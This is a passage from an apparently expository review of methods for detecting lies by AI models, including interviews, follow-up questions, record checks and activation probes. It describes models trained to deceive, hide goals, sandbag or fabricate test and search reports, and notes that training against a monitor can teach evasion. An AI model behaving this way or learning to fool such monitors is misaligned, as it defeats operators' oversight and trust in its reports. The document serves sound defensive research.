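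The model that lied in 93% of its answers kept nearly all of those lies under the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them, with more false alarms. This is one reason to keep a second monitor out of training, as Cundy and Gleave advise. If flags drop, the second monitor can show whether the model has become more honest or better at evading detection, provided it doesn't miss the same lies as the first.

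These thresholds may not hold elsewhere. The experiment used one synthetic dataset, simulated raters and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and model size had no clear effect. Larger models might learn evasion from fewer examples, but activation probes also tend to work better on them. GPT-4o labeled which answers were lies and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so the difference between 8% and 15% in the table may mean little, but the difference between 8% and 93% is far too large to be explained by labeling errors.

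A developer can create similar pressure without using a monitor in training. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags. That version may be the most honest of the ten, or it may be the one whose lies the monitor is worst at detecting, and the flag count alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Still, choosing among ten models creates much weaker pressure than thousands of training steps.

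## Questioning the speaker and checking the facts

A monitor that only reads is limited to what the speaker chose to write. An investigator can also ask questions and look for evidence elsewhere. Many deception researchers turned to these methods after decades of finding only weak cues, and Brennen and Magnussen (2022) note in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* that this change has been called a paradigm shift. If liars and honest people differ too little in what they volunteer, an interviewer may be able to create a situation in which they differ more.

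### Questions that are harder for liars

An honest person can usually answer an unexpected question from memory, while a liar with a prepared story has to invent an answer. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* describes an experiment in which pairs of people claimed to have had lunch together, some of them falsely. All the pairs had time to prepare before interviewers asked about minor details, such as who arrived first and who sat closest to the door. Inconsistent answers helped observers identify the liars.

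Unexpected questions have also exposed people using false identities. *False Identity Detection Using Complex Sentences* reports about 95% accuracy, but the method relied partly on how slowly people answered and how they moved the mouse, which a written statement doesn't record. The technique is also of little use against a plain denial, because someone who only says "I didn't do it" has given no story to ask about.

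Interviewers can also make their questioning more demanding, for example by asking for the events in reverse order. If lying already takes more mental effort than telling the truth, the extra task should cause more trouble for a liar than for an honest person. This method doesn't always help (*A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*). Liars can also rehearse, which reduces the effort of lying.

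In 2017, Vrij, Fisher and Blank published a meta-analysis of interviews in which the interviewer adds mental load, asks unexpected questions or encourages the speaker to say more. Average accuracy was about 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Levine and two colleagues reanalysed the same data and found a much smaller advantage. They argued that the most favourable results came from the least reliable data, and that unusual control groups had made the new methods look better.

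In a later meta-analysis by Mac Giolla and Luke, as quoted by Brennen and Magnussen, observers in general correctly classified 62% of truth-tellers and 50% of liars. The average, 56%, is the same as the 2017 analysis gave for standard interviews. Trained observers reached 75% in the best-controlled studies, but there were signs of publication bias.

Even trained observers may be less accurate in practice than their experimental results suggest. An observer who judges many statements in one experiment can learn how long or detailed a typical account in that set is. A police officer with one suspect and one account has no other accounts to compare it with. Brennen and Magnussen suggest counting only each observer's first judgment, which would show how much of the accuracy comes from this learning.

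### Using evidence the speaker doesn't know about

In the strategic use of evidence, an interviewer who has independent information holds it back while the suspect gives a free account, then reveals it late and gradually. Liars who don't know what information the interviewer has may contradict it.

Take the two employees from the missing-cash example. The honest one said that they left around six, forgot their keys and went straight back. The liar said, "We left at five and went home." Suppose the investigator has a door log showing that both employees' cards opened the office shortly after six. The interview with the liar might go like this:

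1. The investigator asks for an account of the evening and doesn't interrupt or mention the log. The liar repeats that they left at five with a friend.
2. The investigator asks the liar and the friend separately who locked the door. Their answers differ, which is a reason to keep asking but could also be a lapse of memory.
3. The investigator asks whether the liar came back later, and whether anyone else had their card. The liar answers no to both.
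4. The investigator reveals that someone entered after six, and then that it was the liar's card.

The liar must now change the story or dispute the log. If the investigator had started with the log, the liar could have claimed to have gone back for keys. The honest employee's account already fits the log, so revealing it late doesn't harm them.

The contradiction still doesn't prove theft, because an employee might hide a return to the office for an unrelated, embarrassing reason. Innocent people also sometimes contradicted the evidence in the experiments, so Brennen and Magnussen treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further.

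They consider this the most promising method that relies on human interviewers. They list average effects of 1.06 and 1.72 standard deviations from two meta-analyses, compared with 0.49 for the checkable details discussed earlier. These averages come from few studies, most of which used staged crimes, although police officers conducted the interviews in several. The method also requires skilled work and good evidence from the start, so it suits a case with one suspect better than mass screening.

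Levine argues more broadly for judging what people say against its context and outside evidence, and paying less attention to how they say it. When Park, Levine and colleagues asked people in 2002 how they had discovered a lie, most had learned of it from other people, physical evidence or a confession. In experiments that Blair, Levine and Shaw published in 2010, people with relevant background information judged about 75% of statements correctly, compared with 57% for those without it. Someone who knows that the office computers were down all evening can reject a colleague's claim to have worked late on one, however sincere the colleague sounds.

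Some of the background information bears directly on whether the statement is true, so the 75% accuracy doesn't show that context makes people better at judging from a speaker's behavior whether they are lying. This helps Levine's argument, but it also means that an investigator's accuracy depends on what information is available.

### Interviewing a language model

Some of these techniques suit language models better than people. An operator can copy a conversation, ask each copy a different question, and discard the answers afterwards, so the model never sees one question before answering another. The operator could also ask several copies the same unexpected question, much as the interviewers did with the lunch pairs. If an agent invented a test run, its copies might give different answers when asked which test was slowest. But copies of one model may also invent the same answer, so agreement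 between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people.

Increasing a liar's mental load is harder to transfer to language models. The model's earlier statements remain in its context, so it doesn't have to remember its story as a person does, and a reasoning model can work out each reply before giving it. The strategic use of evidence also loses some of its surprise when the agent can see the output of its own commands and may have learned that operators keep logs.

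### Unrelated follow-up questions

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, introduced a way of questioning models that has no close human counterpart. They hypothesized that a model that has just lied will answer later questions differently, even questions unrelated to the lie. They counted a false answer as a lie if the model answered correctly when asked in an ordinary way.

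The method uses the same 48 yes-or-no questions every time. Of these, 24 concern lying, such as whether it sometimes feels good to lie. Another 10 are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The remaining 14 have no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no, or a question in an invented language. The procedure has three steps:

1. After the suspected lie, ask one of the questions and record the answer.
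2. Reset the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie and ask the next question, until the model has answered all 48.
3. Give the list of answers to a logistic regression, which calculates the probability that the original statement was a lie.

The team trained the classifier on lies and honest answers that they had instructed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to give. They then tested the classifier without retraining it.

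| Lies in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, instructed to lie about new topics | Above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5, instructed to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| GPT-3, four versions trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-7B, five versions trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5, role-play with a motive to lie but no instruction | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5, agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

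The transfer from instructed lies to trained ones is impressive because no instruction to lie could have influenced the trained models' answers. The last two rows are closer to the lies an operator would worry about, and the method did much worse on them. Using the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", rather than only its answers, raised the 0.42 to 0.74, but many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

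Further tests suggest that the classifier detects a continuing tendency to lie more than the lie itself. Across a range of prompts, its score correlated between 0.84 and 0.96 with how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. It raised false alarms when a model had been told to lie but hadn't yet lied, and it missed lies when the model had been told to be truthful from then on. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answer with a false one, the score stayed low, so the classifier wasn't simply detecting false statements.

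This makes the method better suited to a chatbot that a scammer has set up to lie throughout a conversation than to a coding agent that lies once about its tests. There is no reason to expect that one lie to change the agent's answer to a question about Venezuela. In the role-play scenarios, the factual questions alone gave an AUROC of only 0.53 from the answers and 0.64 from the probabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that some settings needed a different threshold, which an operator can't choose without labelled examples.

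Later tests have been less favourable. Classifiers of this kind had balanced accuracy near chance in many settings of Liars' Bench. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors based on answer probabilities became much less accurate on lies that models had been trained to tell. The early results are still good evidence that one lie can affect a model's later answers, but not that it does so reliably.

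### Asking the model whether it lied

A simpler method is to ask about the statement directly. This failed with GPT-3.5, which never admitted to a lie when Pacchiardi and colleagues asked, "Did you just lie?" Newer models do better. In November 2025, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, which compared ways of making models honest with ways of detecting their lies. They used 32 models that were dishonest in different ways, including some trained to conceal information or pursue hidden goals. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* gives these results:

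| Aim | Technique | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model honest | None | 27% honest |
| | Honesty fine-tuning | 52% honest |
| | Honesty fine-tuning and prompting | 65% honest |
| Detect lies | Ask the model to classify its own statements | AUROC 0.82 |
| | Ask a version with honesty fine-tuning | AUROC 0.88 |

Honesty fine-tuning means training a model on examples of honest behaviour, such as honest answers to prompts that encourage deception, or confessions to an earlier deception. The examples were unrelated to the test settings. Simple prompting and fine-tuning did better than more elaborate techniques, which included probes for truth, steering (changing a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty), fuzzing (adding random noise to the network) and training the model to adopt a separate honest persona.

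Even the best detector here would perform poorly when lies are rare. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 would catch only about 25% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. In the honesty results, the models were still not honest in about a third of cases after the best treatment.

Training a model to confess can work much better in narrower tests. The same digest describes *Spilling the Beans*, which trained GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting simple factual errors. When questioned, the model then admitted to hidden objectives in agent tasks with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 without the training. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of detections that are right, and 1 is perfect. The training didn't stop the model from pursuing the objectives.

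But fine-tuning may also remove the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li applied this kind of training to models that secretly followed coded instructions in a user's prompt, and found that the models often stopped following them. If a model no longer follows such instructions, its denial that it does so is true. An auditor who sees more honest answers after fine-tuning therefore has to check whether the hidden behaviour is still there.

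The wording of the question matters too. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that their third-person question worked better than "Did you lie?" because a model playing a role may avoid breaking character, which a question about some other AI doesn't require.

### Models that nobody built for the experiment

Models that researchers train to lie may be poor stand-ins for models that deceive people in ordinary use. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of specially trained models and found only limited evidence, for most families, that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. These models often refuse or give false answers when asked about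 the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the knowledge.

The team wrote questions on 12 topics. For testing, they kept 90 questions that often drew inaccurate answers, and they compiled more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against. They focused on two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters.

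The three techniques that drew out the most truth were honesty fine-tuning, putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions into the conversation first, and dropping the chat format to have the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller Qwen model's answers normally revealed 26% of the facts, but 73% after honesty fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data didn't mention the censored topics, so the model must have learned these facts earlier.

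Some of this improvement may have little to do with honesty. Filling the conversation with ordinary chat also made the answers more truthful, as did fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that such techniques may work by weakening the model's ability to hide information. Why the facts come out doesn't matter much to an investigator, but a technique that relies on weak censorship training may fail on a model that conceals information more robustly.

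To detect lies, the team showed each model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether the answer was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model. Asking directly about "your last response" was less reliable. The larger model too often said its truthful answers were inaccurate, and the smaller one confessed to inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

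Casademunt and colleagues conclude that lie detection "may be a surprisingly easy problem". Their results support this mainly for false statements about public events. GPT-4.1 mini also supplied the reference facts, so its performance isn't an independent measure of how well a judge could do. The team left out answers on which its measures of honesty disagreed, which made the task easier. A model trained to censor its answers may also never have been trained to defend them when judging a transcript. A model trying to protect a lie, however, could have a reason to call the lie true.

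### Comparing a report with the record

An operator can avoid many of these difficulties by checking what the model claims to have done. This requires no theory of how liars write or answer questions. It would catch false claims of having completed tasks, which Casademunt and colleagues mention in OpenAI's o3. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results that it knew the user couldn't verify, but an operator with the search records could have checked them.

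The check starts by splitting the report into separate claims and finding a record for each. An invented report from a coding agent might give these results:

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the full test suite." | Command log | No test command: false |
| "All 212 tests pass." | Operator runs the tests | All 212 pass: true |
| "I changed only the login module." | File history | Two other files changed: false |
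| "The bug was caused by a timing error." | No direct record | Unresolved |

An operator can find out whether the code works by running the tests again, but can find out whether the agent ran them only from the log. Here the agent had no test results to base its second claim on, but the claim is true, so an operator who checked only the code would have accepted the whole report.

The records used to check an agent's report must be complete, and the agent must not be able to edit them. If it can edit its log, it can add a test run that never happened. If the log misses commands that the agent started through another program, an honest report of those commands will look false. Some claims can't be checked against any record, such as an agent's explanation of why it chose one solution over another.

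Someone deciding whether to use the code may only need to know that a claim is false. But the record doesn't show what the agent believed. An automatic formatting tool could have changed the two other files without the agent noticing. Whether the agent lied or made a mistake affects what a developer should fix, since better tools may prevent mistakes but won't stop a model from lying.

An operator could look for the missing evidence by copying the conversation up to the point where the agent wrote its report and asking the copy a neutral question about which commands it has run. If the copy answers that it hasn't run the tests, the agent probably had that information when it claimed otherwise. If the copy also claims to have run them, the agent may be mistaken, or it may be lying both times.

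Confronting the agent with the log afterwards is less informative, because an admission could reflect a tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests, and a denial could be a lie or a mistake. When Pacchiardi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 follow-up questions, it stood by its lies in more than 80% of cases. Before treating a confession as evidence, an operator should make the same accusation after reports known to be honest and measure how often the agent confesses.

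## Probes that read a model's internal activations

An agent that falsely reports running tests may repeat the claim when questioned, and the operator may have no log to check it against. A developer with access to the model's internals can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computed while writing the report. If these differ between statements the model represents as true and those it doesn't, a monitor could detect a lie that reads exactly like a true statement.

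### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text as tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which are its activations. A linear probe turns one such list into a single score. Building and using one takes five steps:

1. Collect honest and dishonest responses, preferably in pairs that are otherwise alike.
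2. Run them through the model and save the activations of certain tokens at a certain layer.
3. Train a logistic regression on the saved activations. As with the word-based classifiers described earlier, training gives every number a weight. The weights form a list *w*, and training also sets a constant *b*.
4. Score a new message. For a token with activations *h*, the score is *w*·*h* + *b*, which means multiplying each activation by its weight, adding up the products and adding *b*. Then average the scores over the tokens of the message.
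5. Flag the message if the average is above a threshold. Researchers often choose the threshold at which the probe flags 1% of ordinary chat responses.

Suppose each token had only two activations, with *w* = (1.0, −0.5) and *b* = −0.2. Three tokens from "I ran the full test suite and everything passes" might then give these scores:

| Token | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ran | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 |
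| suite | (0.4, 1.0) | 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.3 |
| passes | (1.5, 0.2) | 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.2 |

The average is 0.73, so a threshold of 0.6 would flag the message.

Averaging scores can hide a lie in a long report. If nine honest sentences score −0.2 each and one lie scores 0.73, the report averages about −0.11 and passes. Taking the highest token score instead would catch the lie, but a single odd token could trigger a false alarm. Some probes read only one token. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) used the last token of the prompt, so the score was ready before the model wrote anything.

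*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes did little better than guessing at early layers and were most accurate about two thirds of the way through the network.

### Lies that read like the truth

Some lies, such as the gender-secret model's denials, can match an honest reply word for word, but the activations may still differ. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so only its denials were lies. With the models' reasoning removed from the transcripts, a probe separated its lies from the other model's true denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

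A probe can detect a lie only if the model represents the statement as false while making it. In principle that is an advantage, since an honest mistake, such as an agent misreading yesterday's log as today's, should not trigger the probe. But a model may represent the same fact in one situation and not in another. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to behave normally with free users. When the model denied this goal to enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the denials at a false positive rate of 2%. When it denied the goal to free users, the probe caught only 2%, so an auditor testing it as a free user would probably miss the goal. The team suggests that the model, in its role for free users, may "believe" it has no such goal.

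Such explanations are hard to check. Another model, trained to do badly at maths, denied doing so, and the probe barely separated these denials from honest ones (AUROC 0.63). The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has the goal until it sees the example. But Cooney and colleagues, who built the maths models, found that the models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, so the information is available to them in some situations. If researchers could explain every miss by saying the model lacked the belief, no miss would count against a probe, so they need separate evidence of what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues used activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words, but these also need validation.

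A general lie detector also works only if different lies produce similar patterns in the activations. Boxo and colleagues trained a probe, erased from the activations the pattern it used, and trained another on what was left. They could repeat this about 20 times in a small model and nearly 100 times in larger ones before accuracy fell to chance. Larger models may represent deception in many ways at once. The deceptive texts may also have differed from the honest ones in many ways unrelated to deception, and each new probe may have found another of these differences.

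### A threshold that was too low

The best-known probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They trained it on the same true factual statements placed after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, so the probe learned the difference the instruction makes. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, and the sentence could still have ended in a lie at that point, but no training example contained a finished lie.

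They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary chat responses. It should have averaged the scores within each response, then set the threshold so that 1% of responses exceeded it. With the correct threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in the same role-play scenarios.

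The correction made the result worse, so the correct threshold must have been higher than the original. This is surprising because averages usually vary less than single tokens, which should have lowered the threshold and caught more lies. One possible reason is that pooling tokens gives long responses most of the influence, whereas the correct method gives a three-word answer as much weight as a long one, and an average over three words can be extreme.

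The 1% false positive rate applies only to ordinary chat, and the rate could be higher for honest answers given under pressure or in character. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that the threshold was unstable, and that a small adjustment, such as using a different layer, could greatly change how many lies the probe caught.

### From instructed lies to trained ones

Most early evidence for probes came from models that researchers had instructed to lie. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether detectors also work on lies that models have learned through training. They compared four detectors:

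- The Apollo probe, which follows the recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and averages over the tokens of the answer, skipping the reasoning.
- A new "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the activations at the model's yes or no to the question "did you lie in the last message?". The training examples include liars who confess and liars who double down, so the probe has to separate a false "no" from a true one.
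- The unrelated-questions classifier from the previous section, using the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
- The chain-of-thought judge described earlier.

For instructed lies, the team asked each of 31 models trivia questions that it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The test set had 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying through orders, pressure or role-play. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

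The trained lies came from 13 models based on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The team wrote instructions that gave a model one of seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety or praising itself over rival models. The team then recorded how the model behaved under those instructions, edited the transcripts for consistency, and trained the model on them without the instructions. One of the 14 combinations of version and behaviour didn't lie consistently enough to use.

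To check that the models held the beliefs they denied, the team used tasks whose answers depend on the belief but that don't ask about it. For example, "I was very pleased with the trip" has a masculine and a feminine form in French. A model that secretly took the user to be female wrote the feminine form when asked to translate it. On tasks like this, one Qwen version of the gender models used the intended gender in 60% of cases, and the other did in 78%. A perfect score isn't expected, because many of the tasks have acceptable answers that avoid gender.

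The table gives the median results for the three detectors that don't read reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because these models had learned to reason openly about what they hid.

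The two probes ranked trained lies equally well, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.65 comes mostly from the threshold. Even with the best threshold, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of at most about 0.68 under the bell-curve assumption used earlier.

The drop could be due to the training or to the kind of lie. To find out, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender instructions without training it on them. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were still close to chance, so they fail on this kind of lie whether the model is trained or instructed to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop. Training the Apollo probe on more varied examples didn't help it detect instructed lies, where its median went from 0.84 to 0.81.

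Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors add useful evidence to an audit, from a strong hope, that they can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with at least 95% probability". They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far from achievable.

Later in 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results from the same trained models. They had assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, most of them conversations with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". They also used a more complex probe, a small neural network that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. After each denial they added "Did you respond truthfully?", scored the conversation once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and subtracted one score from the other. This removes much of the effect of conversation-specific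 features unrelated to honesty. The AUROC was above 0.90 for four of the seven hidden behaviours, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender secrets, and 0.63 for the maths model.

This is less of an advance for probes than it seems. The team kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged, which probably removed difficult cases. Comparing the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying the lie also worked just as well as probing, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for both methods when the Bird Labs model is included. An auditor could get those probabilities without seeing the model's activations.

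### Personas and confounders

Probes can learn confounders just as text classifiers can. Von Klinski and colleagues looked for them in eight earlier probes by having models play characters with false beliefs. Their dataset has 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models. The 15 characters include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The researchers wrote about 100 questions for each character that the character would get wrong. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once in character. One model, playing a conspiracy theorist, wrote that the government had obviously filmed the Moon landing on a secret set.

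Most of the earlier probes separated true answers from false ones well. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The team therefore inserted both answers after the same character prompt and scored them again.

They also built three tests in which a suspected confounder points the wrong way:

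- Likelihood. Earlier examples in the conversation reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes the more probable continuation.
- Persona belief. The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so.
- Compliance. The model must answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

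The table shows AUROCs for Llama. Below 0.5, a probe rates true answers as more deceptive than false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Characters, different prompts | Characters, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
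| Characters with a motive to lie or tell the truth (same team) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and false answers to the same prompt (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| The same with another topic, plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

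Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 on the compliance test, and its results were reversed on several other tests. Because the compliance test sets truth against compliance, a score near zero shows only that compliance had the larger effect on the probe, which may still respond to truth.

The new probe's training data include yes-or-no questions where the model is told to give the wrong answer. In these cases, the false answer is both obedient and more probable, so the probe can't use either feature as a proxy for truth. Its perfect scores on the confounder tests are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say. Its score of 0.98 on characters under the same prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. Across all three models, the probe stayed above 0.90 on both versions of the character test. Other confounders probably remain, since on one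 Gemma model the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on all three confounder tests but only 0.17 on characters under the same prompt. The test questions also concern well-known facts, which are quite different from an agent's claims about its own recent actions.

These problems closely resemble those in the human datasets. In much probe training, honest examples follow one instruction and dishonest ones another, so a probe can detect the instruction rather than dishonesty, much as a classifier could detect paid writing in the hotel reviews. Inserting both answers after the same prompt removes this clue, as taking both texts from the same person did in DEFABEL. Classifiers fell almost to chance on DEFABEL, but here the results ranged from 0.33 to 0.90. Of the earlier probes, Cundy and Gleave's performed best, probably because the two answers in each training pair followed the same prompt.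 However, the honest answer in those pairs always agreed with information in the prompt and the lie contradicted it, which may be why the probe did so badly on compliance.

Fine-tuning can be a confounder too, much like differences between writers. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained one version of each of five small models on correct answers and another on wrong answers. Probes distinguished the two versions' activations almost perfectly, but a control experiment showed that fine-tuning leaves a strong trace of its own, whatever the data contain. Zolfaghari found this trace largely separable from the one linked to wrong answers, but the probe's AUROC for the latter fell to near chance when the questions were reworded. A probe that compares a model fine-tuned to lie with one that was not fine-tuned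 could score well by detecting only the fine-tuning.

Confounders in activations are harder to notice than confounders in text, because nobody can spot the name of a website in a list of weights. They are easier to test for, though, because researchers can insert any answer after any prompt and record the activations, which they can't do with people. But the model didn't choose the inserted answer, so a strange score may partly reflect how unlikely the text was.

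### Do activations add anything to the text?

A good score for a probe doesn't show that it needed the activations, since the text alone might have been enough. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim tested this in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025) and found only a weak advantage for monitors with access to activations. Goyal, Cen and Ho varied how much of a model an auditor can see in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). The table shows their results beside two other direct comparisons, with all figures given as AUROCs.

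| Task | Without activations | With activations |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies, 100 labelled examples (Goyal and colleagues) | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Instructed lies, 3,000 labelled examples (Goyal and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| An agent about to leak a secret (Raghav) | 0.75 prompted monitor; 0.96 trained word-count classifier | 0.98 |
| Hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 0.977 | 0.987 |
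| Hidden side tasks in BashArena (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 0.976 | 0.980 |

In the study by Goyal and colleagues, activations helped most when labelled examples were scarce, and nearly all of the gain came from the layer closest to the output. But the text classifier used for comparison was weak. It received only compressed counts of the tokens in the question and the reply, without their order, and in some versions a short summary of how probable the reply was. A language model judge would have correctly classified many of the statements as true or false. Word counts alone still reached between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. This suggests that instructed lies differ from honest answers in wording, since counts give little information about whether an unfamiliar statement is true.

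Activations did not reliably help detect kinds of lies missing from the training data. The average AUROC with full access was 0.67 on these lies, compared with 0.99 on the kind seen in training. For wrong answers to harmful questions, it was close to chance, and adding activations made the results slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra detail lets a classifier fit one type of lie too closely. The text detectors of Hopkins and colleagues seem to have failed in the same way.

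In Raghav's experiment, the activation probe's advantage depended heavily on which text monitor it was compared with. One agent held a secret, such as an access token, that its operator had told it never to share, and another agent kept asking for it for up to 20 rounds. The detectors had to identify the step at which the first agent would give in. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless steps, the probe caught 82% of leaks, while a prompted language model caught 26% at a similar rate of false alarms. But a simple word-count classifier trained on the same labelled steps nearly matched the probe's AUROC, so most of the probe's gain over the prompted model came from the labels. Leaking a secret isn't lying, but comparing probes with a text classifier trained on the same labels would be just as useful in studies of lies.

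Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with stronger text monitors. Their agents did ordinary computer tasks, and some also pursued a hidden task that the user hadn't asked for. After each step, the team added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "No" and "Yes". The text monitors were language models that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The two approaches had nearly equal AUROC, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe for the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after a hidden task began. The result at 1% matters more to an operator because false alarms outnumber correct flags when lies are rare.

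The probes had labelled training data and the text monitors did not, so Raghav's objection applies here too. It is weaker here because the probes' training data came from other kinds of conversation. The comparison also leaves out the strongest text monitors. Commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI did worse than open ones because their providers blocked many of the requests, and no monitor could read the agent's reasoning. These results therefore don't show that a probe beats a capable judge that can read that reasoning.

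A probe's advantage over text monitoring is also easy to misinterpret. Raghav's probe raised alarms when the agent was about to share information it was allowed to share, so the probe was detecting upcoming disclosure more than rule-breaking. Stopping the agent at every alarm would have ended most of the harmless runs.

### Probes in working monitors

Probes take less computation than text monitors, which is one reason to use them even where they are no more accurate. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, and a linear probe adds one multiplication per activation value, while a language model judge has to process the whole transcript. That makes probes a natural first stage in layered monitoring such as OpenAI's.

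Developers also expect text to become less informative. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was worried about this because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As this continues, a chain-of-thought judge would lose evidence, but a probe might not.

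Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These give a reviewer text to read, whereas a linear probe gives only a score. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
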